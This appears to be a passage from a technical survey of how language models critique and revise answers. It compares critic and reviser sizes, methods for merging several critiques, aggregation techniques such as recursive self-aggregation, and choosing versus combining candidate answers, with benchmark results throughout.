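Kim and colleagues tested this with untrained critics on 1,000 writing prompts. They first kept the draft and the reviser the same and replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. In all five comparisons, a judge rated the larger model's critiques higher, by 0.10 to 0.33 points out of 10, but the revisions improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points. When they instead kept the draft and the critique the same and used a larger reviser, the revisions improved by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

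One reason is that a better critique can require more than the reviser can do. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, the smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the reviser largely made those changes. The larger critic suggested making the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue work together. Its critique was rated higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser adopted only scattered pieces of it. The judge scored how well the reviser followed each critic's advice, giving it 3.50 out of 10 for the larger critic and 8.75 for the smaller one.

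Kim and colleagues picked this story because it shows the problem clearly. On average, though, the same reviser followed the larger critic's advice less closely but produced slightly better revisions. Following part of an ambitious critique may improve an answer more than following all of a modest one.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on tasks with more objective scores. They varied the size of the drafting model, the critic or the reviser from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and kept the other two at 32 billion. On the meeting-planning task with Qwen3 models, the gap between the best and worst results was 9 percentage points across critic sizes, 16 across drafting-model sizes, and 32 across reviser sizes. On a task about making programs faster, the gap was 4 points for critics and 50 for revisers. The critic's size mattered least on all five tasks, including when they repeated the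 tests with Gemma 3 models.

This is partly because the small critics were better than one might expect. Yang and colleagues rated critiques by hand and found that, on logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques contained no misleading advice, compared with 70% of the largest critic's. The largest critic's main advantage was that it identified more errors.

Still, a 9-point difference matters to someone who needs a working schedule. Yu and colleagues also found some benefit from a larger critic. Revisions beat the draft in 75.8% of comparisons with an untrained Llama 3 critic of 8 billion parameters, and in 82.2% with one of 70 billion. But the average quality of the revised answers rose only from 6.33 to 6.44 out of 10, which is close to what Kim and colleagues found. A larger critic may make a small improvement more dependable without making it much bigger. Training the smaller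 critic on the results of revision helped more, raising its success rate to 84.3% and the average quality to 6.62.

These comparisons all concern the critic's skill, and the critic never has information that the reviser lacks, such as a reference answer or a test result. A short error message from a program could well be more useful than a long critique by a very large model, and the small effect of model size is not evidence against that.

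A weak reviser can make an answer worse even when the critique is good. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 revisers of six sizes on five tasks, and in 12 of the 30 combinations the revised answers were worse on average than the first drafts. They examined 50 answers that the smallest reviser had made worse. In 41 cases the critique was not misleading, but the reviser damaged correct parts of the draft. In the other 9, it followed bad advice that the largest reviser ignored. A reviser given several critiques must make more of these choices about which advice to follow and which parts of each candidate to leave unchanged.

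## How several critiques are merged

When there are several critiques, some repeat each other, some conflict, and one may point out a serious fault that the others miss. How a developer merges them determines which critiques reach the reviser and in what form. There are four main methods.

| Way of merging | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing side by side | Candidates and their critiques | One long prompt | The reviser must sort out repeats and conflicts, and the text may not fit |
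| Summarising | Several critiques | One shorter critique | The reviser can't see what the summary left out or got wrong |
| Contrasting | Candidates with high and low scores | An explanation of the difference, with instructions | The explanation may be wrong about why the scores differ |
| Extracting lessons | Scored attempts at many prompts | A short list of general rules | A rule may not suit the next prompt |

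### An invented example

In an invented example, a user whose flight lands at 12:40 a.m. asks how to get from the airport to the city centre. A model writes five candidate answers, and a critic comments on each one separately.

| Candidate | Recommends | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train | Give the fare. Shorten the directions through the terminal. |
| 2 | Train | The cost is missing. Recommend the train more firmly. |
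| 3 | Train | How much is a ticket? Add directions through the terminal. |
| 4 | Train | The last train leaves at 12:30 a.m., so the user will miss it. |
| 5 | Taxi | State the price. Recommend the train, which is cheaper. |

Four critiques ask for a price, each in different words. These are duplicates, and the reviser needs the request only once.

Critique 1 is that the directions should be shorter, and critique 3 is that there should be more of them. These can both be right, because candidate 1 has half a page of directions and candidate 3 has none. They contradict each other only if the merging step drops the candidate numbers. Critiques 2 and 5 do conflict with critique 4, because they are in favour of the train, which won't be running if critique 4 is correct.

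Suppose the developer merges the critiques by counting and keeps every point that at least two of them make. This rule keeps the request for a price and the recommendation of the train. It drops both comments on directions, which does little harm, but it also drops the comment on the last train, which is the most important one in the table for the user. Without that comment, the revised answer would recommend a train that has already left and give its fare.

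The count misleads because it depends on how noticeable a fault is as well as how common it is. All four train candidates have the timetable problem, but the critic noticed it only once. The two comments in favour of the train also aren't independent, since one model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice.

Counting how many critiques make the same point is better suited to removing repeats and settling matters of taste, such as length. For a factual claim, checking a source, such as a timetable, is safer than going by how many critiques agree.

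### Placing everything side by side

GOLF uses the simplest kind of merging. In Huang and colleagues' notation, slightly adapted, the merged prompt is

- F(x) = {(yᵢ, cᵢ) : rᵢ = 0}
- p_agg(x) = Concat(x, F(x))

Here rᵢ is the reward for candidate yᵢ, F(x) is the set of failed candidates with their critiques, and Concat joins the texts end to end. GOLF then samples a group of revisions from this one prompt, so anything left out of the prompt is unavailable to every revision.

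The formula leaves out every successful candidate. For open-ended prompts, a candidate succeeds if the judge prefers it to the reference answer. If only the taxi answer had succeeded in the airport example, the reviser would receive only the four answers that recommend the train. The prompt template includes an instruction to combine "the best parts from all candidates", but the formula supplies only the failures. The template also shows each candidate's score, but every failure scores 0, so the scores can't help the reviser decide which candidate to rely on.

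No step in the formula would produce the summary printed in the ten-reasons case study. Huang and colleagues list a "critique refiner" in the README of *GOLF*, the code they released, but do not explain whether it summarises, so it is unclear whether the summary was part of the method.

Pasting keeps every comment, including the one about the last train, next to the candidate it describes. This makes clear that "shorten" and "add" refer to different answers. But the reviser must identify the duplicates, resolve the conflicts and pick out the important remark while writing the new answer.

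Length is a more practical problem. For open-ended prompts, Huang and colleagues sample eight candidates of up to 4,096 tokens each and limit the prompt length to 8,192 tokens. Two candidates of the maximum length would fill the prompt, and eight would take 32,768 tokens, four times the limit, even without critiques. For mathematics, each attempt can take up to 6,144 tokens, so only one of that length would fit.

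Most answers are much shorter than the maximum. Eight answers of 600 tokens, each with a critique of 200, need only 6,400 tokens. But for long reports or long chains of reasoning, a developer has to raise the limit, shorten the material or drop some of it. Dropping candidates at random is risky for the same reason as counting. In the airport example, dropping one critique at random has a one in five chance of losing the one about the timetable.

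Even when everything fits in the context window, a reviser that has just read four answers recommending the train may anchor on them and recommend the train too. *CURE* (2026), a method for training models to solve reasoning problems, is designed to reduce such anchoring. The model criticises its attempt, writes high-level hints about strategy, and starts again from a fresh context with those hints. Starting afresh also discards whatever was good in the earlier attempt, unless the hints include it.

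### Summarising the critiques

A summary can remove duplicates and resolve conflicts before the reviser starts. The most explicit procedure comes from Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*. Their system, MultiCritique, merges four critics' comments on one answer, not critiques of several candidates, and they used the results to train a new critic. It works as follows:

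1. GPT-4 prepares a description of the task, a list of criteria and a reference answer. It omits the reference answer for mathematics and code, where it made the critiques too similar.
2. Four models, including GPT-4 itself, criticise the answer separately. Each writes a list of points, and each point has five parts: where the fault is, what is wrong, how to fix it, which criterion it concerns and how serious it is.
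3. GPT-4 reads all four lists and puts each point into one of seven quality categories. Human annotators had defined the categories and rated the severity of each kind of flaw from 1 to 5.
4. GPT-4 writes the final critique. It keeps the accurate points, merges those that overlap, and corrects or removes the flawed ones.

A point is kept if it is accurate, regardless of how many critics made it, so the merged critique could include the lone remark about the last train. But GPT-4 would have to identify the remark as true, and without a timetable it might instead follow the two comments that favour the train.

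Lan and colleagues do not let the critics discuss the answer. In their preliminary tests, models easily changed their critiques after reading others, and the researchers feared that four opinions would shrink to one or two. A debate would also be slower and more expensive. The critiques could influence GPT-4 in the same way in step 3, when it reads all four lists, but Lan and colleagues report that it could generally use the correct critiques to spot flaws in the others.

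To test the merged critiques, they trained copies of the same small model on critiques from different sources and compared them on CriticEval, a benchmark for critique. GPT-4 rated critiques from the model trained on merged data at 5.17 out of 10, and those from models trained on a single critic's data between 4.84 and 5.07. The difference was clearer when other models used the critiques to revise answers to mathematics and coding problems. Those revisions passed 20.92% of the time with the merged data, compared with 19.00% for the best single source.

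That is a modest gain, and some of it may come from GPT-4's editing rather than from having four critics. GPT-4 reviewed and rewrote the merged critiques but not the single-critic data. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4 edit one critic's list in the same way.

Summarising critiques of several candidates is harder than summarising several critiques of one answer. In MultiCritique, every point concerns the same text and includes the location of the fault. With five airport answers, a summary also needs to include which answer each point belongs to. The summary in GOLF's ten-reasons example describes the economic point only as "missing in some candidates", so a reviser with only the summary couldn't identify which candidates already had it. The summary also dropped the request for clearer examples, which that reviser couldn't recover.

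Giving the reviser both the summary and the original critiques can limit this damage, but the summary then no longer shortens the input.

### Raw records or a written analysis

Some evidence from another field suggests that condensing feedback can make revision steadier as well as less computationally intensive. In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve control policies, which are programs that choose a machine's actions. In their main comparison, the program drove a simulated racing car, and GPT-5-mini revised the program after each test drive.

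The model received feedback in two ways. In one version, it received the whole record of the drive, a table with a row for every time step. In the other, it wrote small programs to analyse the table and received only their results. For example, one analysis of a 1,000-step drive found that the car was off the track for 74 steps and steered back towards the centre in only 14.9% of them.

| | Raw table | Analysis results |
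|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 110,100 | 26,000 |
| Output tokens | 17,900 | 37,500 |
| Driving score during revision | Fell to 415.4 at the second revision | Stayed above 839 |

For comparison, human drivers scored 871 on average. The analysis took more output because the model had to write the analysis programs, but it still halved the total number of tokens. Both versions eventually reached high scores, but the model with the raw table made the program much worse along the way, which matters if a developer can make only one or two revisions. When the model revised the program without feedback from the drives, the score collapsed.

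This supports condensing long records, but it doesn't show that a summary of critiques is better than the critiques themselves. The 14.9% figure was calculated by a program that would give the same number if run again, whereas a language model's summary of eight critiques may misstate some of them. The racing table was also a long list of measurements, which are difficult to interpret directly, while critiques are already interpretations. In both cases, condensing can hide faults. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss any problem the model doesn't test for.

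### Contrasting good and bad candidates

Another approach is to ask why one candidate is better than another. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TPO, a method based on this comparison. It needs only a reward model to score the candidates and a language model to explain the scores, without a separate critic.

TPO samples N candidates for the prompt x and picks the one with the highest score, v, and the one with the lowest, v̂. The same language model, M, then does three things, each with its own instructions P:

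- comparison: L = M(P_loss(x, v, v̂))
- instructions: g = M(P_grad(L))
- revision: v′ = M(P_update(g)), sampled N times

The terms "loss" and "gradient" come from neural network training, where the loss measures the error and the gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. In TPO both are text, and the parameters stay the same. The loss L describes what is good about v and bad about v̂, and the gradient g gives advice for the next version based on L. TPO scores the new candidates with the reward model and adds them to the pool. It then compares the best and worst candidates so far, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds. The user receives the highest-scoring answer from any round.

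In one of Li, Hu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the best universities for studying robotics. The four candidate answers score −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. According to the comparison, the best answer names five universities while the worst names only one. The resulting advice includes adding details about facilities, job placement rates and links with industry.

A contrast is useful because it gives the reviser something to keep as well as something to avoid. A critique of the worst answer alone might recommend adding universities without showing what a better list looks like. However, the reward model outputs only scores, so the language model's explanation of why one answer scored higher is a guess. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores just for their length, the explanation may praise their thoroughness, and each round will make the answers longer. The advice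 about job placement also seems to go beyond the contrast, since the language model can add its own suggestions.

TPO also ignores the candidates ranked between the two it compares, which would be three of the five airport answers. If the taxi answer ranked third, TPO would compare two answers that both recommend the train.

In Li, Hu and colleagues' tests, TPO greatly improved the answers of a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned from example answers but not from preferences between answers. After two rounds of TPO, this model outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a version with full preference training, on nearly every benchmark. But TPO also samples many more answers and returns the one with the highest score, so the comparison doesn't show how much the contrast adds to revising a single answer.

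Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Textual Self-Attention Network* that TPO in effect revises a single answer and wastes the strengths of the others. Their method, TSAN, joins the top few candidates (four in the main tests) into one numbered text. A language model analyses each candidate's strengths and weaknesses as an answer to the prompt, and a further call uses this analysis to combine the candidates into a new answer. TSAN then criticises that answer, writes several revisions of it, and puts the highest-scoring answers so far into the next round.

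Mo and colleagues compare this analysis to attention, the mechanism that language models use to weigh parts of a text. TSAN's weights are written paragraphs rather than the numbers that determine exactly how much each part contributes in ordinary attention. The model therefore need not combine the answers in the proportions suggested in the analysis.

They compared the two methods after three rounds, using a compressed version of the same Llama model. Higher scores are better.

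| Benchmark | No revision | TPO | TSAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 4.91 | 20.18 | 17.05 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 3.01 | 17.95 | 18.57 |
| Arena-Hard 2 (difficult requests) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| XSTest (safety) | 75.2 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 |

Using more candidates did not help consistently. TSAN did better on difficult requests and safety, but TPO had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions. That lead disappeared after correction for length, which suggests that TPO's answers were longer. TPO was also clearly ahead in mathematics, possibly because steps from different proofs may not fit together, whereas good points from different essays often can. Two more rounds raised TSAN's Arena-Hard 2 score by 0.1 and left its other scores in the table unchanged.

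GOLF gives its reviser only failed responses, while TSAN gives its reviser only the four highest-scoring candidates. A group of failures may lack the right idea, and the top four answers may share a fault that only a lower-scoring answer avoids.

### Extracting lessons for later prompts

The methods described so far produce a better answer to the current prompt, but critiques of several attempts can also yield advice for future prompts. In the airport example, "The last train leaves at 12:30 a.m." helps only travellers at that airport, while "Check that the service runs when the user arrives" could improve many answers.

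The Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent describes a method of this kind in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025). Ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The difference, called the advantage, determines how training changes the model's parameters. The training-free version leaves the parameters unchanged and replaces the numerical advantage with a sentence or two of advice, called a "semantic advantage".

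The model attempts each practice problem five times and summarises every attempt. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, it compares the summaries, explains the difference and extracts a lesson. It then adds, deletes or modifies entries in a list of lessons, or leaves the list unchanged. The prompt for every later problem includes this list. If all five attempts had the same result, the model extracts no lesson, just as the attempts in such a group would have an advantage of zero in ordinary GRPO.

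The team ran DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus through 100 practice problems three times, then tested it on problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition. The model could run code throughout. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved over 32 attempts.

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written by the model without practice | 79.8 | 67.3 |
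| From one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| From five attempts, without the correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| From five attempts, with the correct answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Lessons that the model wrote without practice were slightly harmful. Five attempts worked better than one, by 2.3 and 4.0 points. That could be because the model compared good attempts with bad ones, or because it had five times as much material to learn from. Comparing attempts without the correct answers worked little better than a single attempt, so knowing which attempts succeeded seems to matter. The improvements are small in absolute terms. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 5.4 points is between one and two more problems solved.

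A weaker model may not be able to use its lessons. On questions that required searching the web, QwQ-32B answered 27.5% correctly on the first attempt without lessons and 25.5% with them, but its chance of success within three attempts rose from 43.1% without lessons to 45.1% with them. The lessons may have led it to try more varied approaches without making any one attempt more reliable.

Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TextualRL*, also learn from groups with uniform results, but they treat these more cautiously. Their method improves the written instructions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. It runs each task several times and handles the results in three ways:

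- **Some attempts succeed and others fail.** The critic looks for the earliest visible difference in what the agent did, and proposes at most one rule based on it.
- **All attempts succeed.** There is no failure for comparison, so the critic looks for useful behaviour that appears in at least two different tasks. It proposes a rule only if the instructions don't already cover that behaviour.
- **All attempts fail.** The critic looks for the same cause of failure in at least two tasks and suggests a repair. The repair is only a hypothesis, because none of the attempts shows what would have worked.

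A general rule needs support from two different tasks because an agent making the same mistake in eight attempts at one task is strong evidence about that task but weak evidence for a general rule. TextualRL merges duplicate attempts and records how many there were, but it doesn't count them as support from separate tasks.

The method also gives weight to minority evidence. The critic records observations on "evidence cards", separately from its proposed rules, and can write a card even when it has no change to suggest. In Huai and colleagues' illustration, one proposed rule is that the agent should write only the answer. A card describes a successful response that had the answer in the required field and an explanation outside it. The method therefore narrows the rule to allow such explanations when the task permits them. Merging only the proposed changes would have lost this exception,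 because the successful response didn't need any change.

Finally, TextualRL tests the revised instructions on tasks that the critic hasn't seen and keeps them only if the success rate rises. This guards against a persuasive but harmful set of rules. The test doesn't show which rule in the set helped, and it can reject a good rule along with a bad one.

Across six benchmarks, TextualRL's finished instructions raised GPT-5.5's average success rate by 24.4 percentage points and that of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B by 15.3. Most of this improvement does not depend on grouping attempts by task, because SkillOpt, an earlier method that analyses successes and failures in separate batches, improved the two models by about 23.5 and 12.1 points. The remaining differences of 0.9 and 3.2 points also include the effect of TextualRL's evidence cards.

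## How the revised answer is written: combining, choosing or copying

A reviser with several candidates in its prompt can copy or repair the best one, combine parts of several, or ignore them all and answer the question again. Each option leaves a different trace in the final text. The table uses the airport example, in which four candidates recommend a train that has stopped running and one recommends a taxi.

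| What the reviser does | Sign in the revised answer | In the airport example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses one candidate | Nearly the same text as that candidate | The taxi answer, unchanged |
| Repairs one candidate | Mostly one candidate's text, with local changes | The taxi answer with a price added |
| Joins parts of several | Details that appear only in different candidates | The taxi recommendation with candidate 1's directions through the terminal |
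| Writes something new | A main point that no candidate contains | A night bus |

These signs are clearer in long answers than in short ones. If the answer is a number such as 204, a reviser that copied it and one that worked it out again will give the same result. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by changing what the reviser sees. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) built a task whose answer was the sum of two values, each of which appeared in a different wrong candidate. A model with 4 billion parameters got the sum right 76.7% of the time when it saw the candidates, but never when it saw only their final answers or only the problem. Even a small model can therefore combine information from several candidates if the task requires it, though it may have easier options on ordinary problems.

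In most research on this step, the reviser receives only the prompt and the candidates, without critiques. This procedure, usually called aggregation, can show what the candidates contribute by themselves.

### Recursive Self-Aggregation

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, have one model combine its own solutions many times over. Their algorithm, RSA, works as follows:

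1. The model writes N separate solutions to the problem.
2. The software draws N random sets from these, each with K different solutions.
3. For each set, the model reads the problem and the K solutions and writes an improved solution. The N new solutions replace the old ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model has done T rounds.
5. The software picks one of the final N solutions at random as the answer.

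In the main tests, N was 16, K was 4 and T was 10, so RSA generated roughly 160 solutions for each problem. It uses no critic, scores or answer key. RSA picks its final answer at random, so a high score requires most of the final solutions to be correct.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The majority vote uses about as many solutions as RSA.

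| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 43.91 | 27.17 | 49.63 | 41.85 |
| Ten rounds of revising one solution | 53.33 | 39.17 | 51.40 | 43.5 |
| One round of combining four | 56.51 | 36.15 | 51.94 | 45.91 |
| Majority vote | 68.33 | 35.00 | not applicable | 48.2 |
| RSA | 73.18 | 47.55 | 56.72 | 47.39 |

A single round of combining helped, but on AIME voting alone achieved most of RSA's gain. RSA had a clearer advantage on HMMT, where it scored 20 points higher than a single solution and voting scored only 8 points higher. RSA also works for code, where voting is impractical because two correct programs are rarely identical.

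Venkatraman and colleagues also tracked the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions was correct. On the mathematics problems, this share stayed fairly level from round to round, while the solutions' average accuracy rose towards it. RSA seems mostly to spread correct answers that were already in the first batch, because the share should have risen if RSA often solved problems that every first attempt got wrong. On the programming problems, the share fell by 6 to 8%, so for some problems the model replaced all the correct programs with incorrect ones.

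Showing the model two solutions at a time instead of one gave the largest improvement, and most tasks gained little beyond three. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the model cannot attend properly to a very long prompt. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) makes the same point about aggregation in general, since each candidate lengthens the prompt and language models get worse at using long inputs full of distracting material. A developer with 16 candidates may do better with several small sets than with one prompt containing them all. Small sets would also ease the length problem in GOLF, but would require many more calls.

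### Training a reviser on groups where the majority is wrong

RSA relies on the model's existing ability to compare solutions. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, train that ability directly. Their reviser, AggLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and reads eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In the prompt, they warn it that "any, all, or none" of the solutions may be correct and instruct it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. The reviser gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.

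Zhao and colleagues call a group of sampled responses hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. On easy groups, a reviser can earn the reward by repeating the majority answer, so it learns to look for a correct minority answer only from hard groups. The researchers therefore kept every hard group in the training set and added half as many easy ones.

| Reviser for eight solutions | AIME 2025 score |
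|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 35.68 |
| None (majority vote) | 45.89 |
| Untrained model | 44.85 |
| Trained on hard groups only | 46.06 |
| Trained on hard groups and half as many easy ones | 50.00 |
| Trained on all groups, with 2.7 easy for each hard | 46.70 |

Training on hard groups alone gave little improvement because rewards became too rare, and the training method, GRPO, gets no training signal from an example when every attempt at it fails. The exact mix mattered less, since results were about the same when the number of easy groups was anywhere from 5% to 50% of the number of hard ones.

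AggLM's lead over voting was largest when few of the eight solutions shared the most common answer, and it disappeared when most of them agreed. AggLM also worked on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, solving 53.01% of the HMMT 2024 problems compared with 44.58% for voting. On AIME, AggLM solved 50.00% of the problems, but at least one of the original eight solutions was correct for 61.38% of them. Always choosing a correct solution when there was one would therefore beat AggLM without writing anything new.

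### The case for choosing

Asking the reviser to write a new answer may be an unnecessary risk if choosing an existing one could achieve so much. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) train a model that reads the candidates and outputs only the number of the best one. They justify this partly by citing a finding that combined answers are often copies of one input.

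In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a reviser with 3 billion parameters to read five candidate solutions and give a final answer. They then checked whether each final answer matched a candidate's. On the MATH test set, 75.6% of the reviser's answers were correct and matched a candidate, and 3.6% were correct and new, for a total of 79.2% correct. Across five test sets, at least 88% of the correct answers matched a candidate. Most of the others may not have been new, because when Qi and colleagues read them, they found that the scoring program had usually failed to extract an answer because of its format.

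This is good evidence about Qi and colleagues' reviser, but it doesn't show that revisers in general copy. Their prompt included an instruction to "identify one correct answer from the proposed candidates", so copying an answer was consistent with the instruction. They also compared only final answers, and a reviser that joined steps from two solutions could reach the same number as a third. When they removed the last 10% of each solution, where the answer usually is, the reviser could still produce answers, though less accurately, so it could do more than copy.

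Choosing has a practical advantage in training, because a program can check every candidate in advance, while each newly written answer needs its own check. A model that can only choose can also gain a lot over voting. With eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, Toshniwal and colleagues' trained selector scored 54.17% on AIME 2025 and 36.25% on HMMT 2025, which was 1.6 and 11.3 points better than voting. AggLM, which uses the same base model but may write a new answer, beat voting by 4.1 and 5.4 points on those competitions. The two experiments used different samples and training data, so they don't show which approach is better.

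*C-Evolve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing and combining more directly, on text instead of numbers. Its method develops three sets of instructions for a model, collects an answer from each, and uses a language model to produce one final answer from the three. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, accuracy was 42.85% when that language model chose the most representative answer and 38.66% when it summarized all three. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the summaries' tendency to include material that was in none of the answers.

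The test is probably another reason, because an IFBench answer passes only if it follows every instruction, and joining two answers can break a rule that both obeyed. For instance, two lists of exactly three points can easily become a list of five. This was also a single comparison with one small model. The instructions developed separately under each method, so the summarising and choosing versions did not work from the same answers.

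A new answer can also go without checks that the candidates passed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles in which a judge may combine correct parts of several flawed candidates into a new solution. The judge writes the finished grid instead of a program that produces it, so software cannot verify the solution in the usual way, and mistakes in arithmetic or in drawing the grid can go unnoticed. A program made by joining two tested programs also needs to be tested again.

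Choosing is the safer default when an answer is either right or wrong and at least one candidate is probably right. It's less suitable for questions like the one asking for ten reasons, where the good points may be spread across several candidates.

### What comes from the candidates and what from the reviser

When a combined answer is better, one candidate may have been very good, the variety of candidates may have helped, or the reviser may already have known the answer. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tried to separate these explanations. The same reviser answered 200 factual questions from the FRAMES benchmark under four conditions. The candidates came first from a weaker panel of three models and then from a stronger one, and the reviser saw only the models' short final answers.

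| What the reviser saw | Correct with weaker panel (%) | Correct with stronger panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| One candidate and two empty slots | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| One candidate, repeated three times | 38.8 | 58.7 |
| Three separate candidates | 41.5 | 62.0 |

The quality of the candidates made the most difference. Compared with no candidates, three weak ones lowered the reviser's accuracy by 5 points, and three strong ones raised it by 15.5 points. The models that wrote the strong candidates were also allowed to reason for much longer before answering, so the gap is not due only to the change of models.

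How much different candidates help depends on the baseline. With the stronger panel, using three different candidates scored 6.7 points higher than using one and 3.3 points higher than repeating the same one. With the weaker panel, it scored 3.7 points lower than using one but 2.7 points higher than repeating the same one. A developer who tested only against repetition would conclude that variety helped both panels, and would miss that the weaker panel did better with a single candidate.

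Repetition itself lowered accuracy with weak candidates and raised it with strong ones. This is consistent with the reviser giving more weight to answers that appeared more often, though Kim does not establish that this was the cause. If it was, using eight samples from one model carries the same risk, because several may repeat one mistake.

The reviser also matters, separately from the candidates. In further tests, Kim had each candidate draw on different documents and gave the same candidates to two revisers with different settings. How much the candidates helped or hurt differed between the revisers by 12.6 points on FRAMES and 11.0 on a second benchmark, MultiHopRAG.

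Candidates are also a poor substitute for the documents they draw on. On FRAMES, the reviser answered 65.6% of the questions correctly from the documents alone, 47.2% from the candidates alone, and 65.7% from both. On MultiHopRAG, the figures were 91.0%, 74.7% and 80.7%, so adding candidates to the documents lowered accuracy there. If the candidates rely on sources, the reviser should have those sources too, and it may not need the candidates.

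### When the reviser fails to apply good feedback

A reviser given critiques must also apply them, and it can fail to do so even when they are accurate. The earlier comparisons of model sizes showed that small revisers often fail in this way. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much large models can improve with near-ideal feedback.

Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks. If a model answers a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini gives it feedback and the model tries again, up to ten times in total. GPT-4.1 mini can see the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, the full worked solution. A filter hides the final answer if it appears in the feedback.

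Detailed feedback worked much better than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than without the details. But accuracy usually rose for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the score a model would reach if it applied all of the feedback correctly. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below this ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

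The problem is easiest to see in the multiple-choice tasks, where the models often went back to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong. With four options, a model that never repeated a wrong choice would need at most four attempts.

When Jiang and colleagues classified the questions that stayed unsolved, the most common problem on every task was that the model had failed to apply feedback that was clear and accurate. Some of the remaining errors came from poor feedback, since knowing the answer doesn't guarantee a clear explanation. Raising the temperature with each attempt and rejecting answers the model had already tried both helped, but did not close the gap.

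They found no satisfactory cause. They tested and ruled out the model's confidence in its answer, the complexity of the reasoning, and how familiar the subject was from training data. The questions themselves did not fully explain the problem either, because different models got stuck on different ones.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may be a different size in newer models. The experiment also covers only one answer at a time. A reviser that sees a group of candidates can adopt a correct step from another candidate instead of repairing its own, but it is an open question whether that reduces the problem.

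### Lost answers, shared errors and stray references

Revising from a group of candidate solutions creates new difficulties. Farmanfarmaian took problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 and sorted sets of four candidate solutions by how many were correct. Each candidate ended at its first stated answer. Farmanfarmaian then compared a reviser that saw the four candidates with the same model solving the problem from scratch.

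| Correct candidates out of four | Reviser with candidates (%) | Fresh attempt (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When only one candidate was correct, the reviser failed about a third of the time. It still did far better than voting, which usually discards an answer given by only one candidate. It also appeared to do better than a fresh attempt, but that difference was not statistically significant.

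A longer final answer can similarly omit a useful point that only one candidate makes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 research questions in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. Three models answered each question, an analyst model organised their claims into notes, and a writer composed the final answer from the notes without seeing the original answers. The final answers kept 51.1% of the desirable points that only one candidate had covered, compared with 43.7% when a model combined the three answers in one step.

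About half of these points disappeared even with the more careful method, though a developer can at least use the notes to see whether the analyst or the writer dropped a point. The combined answers scored 70.98 overall, only 0.47 higher than those of Claude Opus 5, the best single model, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The opposite problem occurs when the candidates share an error. In the first row of Farmanfarmaian's table, seeing four wrong solutions cut accuracy from 27.7% to 15.5%. On AIME, 84.5% of the reviser's wrong answers matched a candidate's answer. Some of those matches are coincidence, since 37.1% of the wrong answers from fresh attempts also matched one. The reviser wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt, so it may have accepted the existing work instead of solving the problem.

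Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy. The result is tentative, since only about 20 problems had different scores under the two conditions. But it matters for GOLF, whose reviser receives only failed candidates and so always works with groups of this kind. GOLF's critiques produce a net gain only if they more than make up for any harm the candidates do. For mathematics, the critiques include the correct answer, which should make a net gain much easier to achieve.

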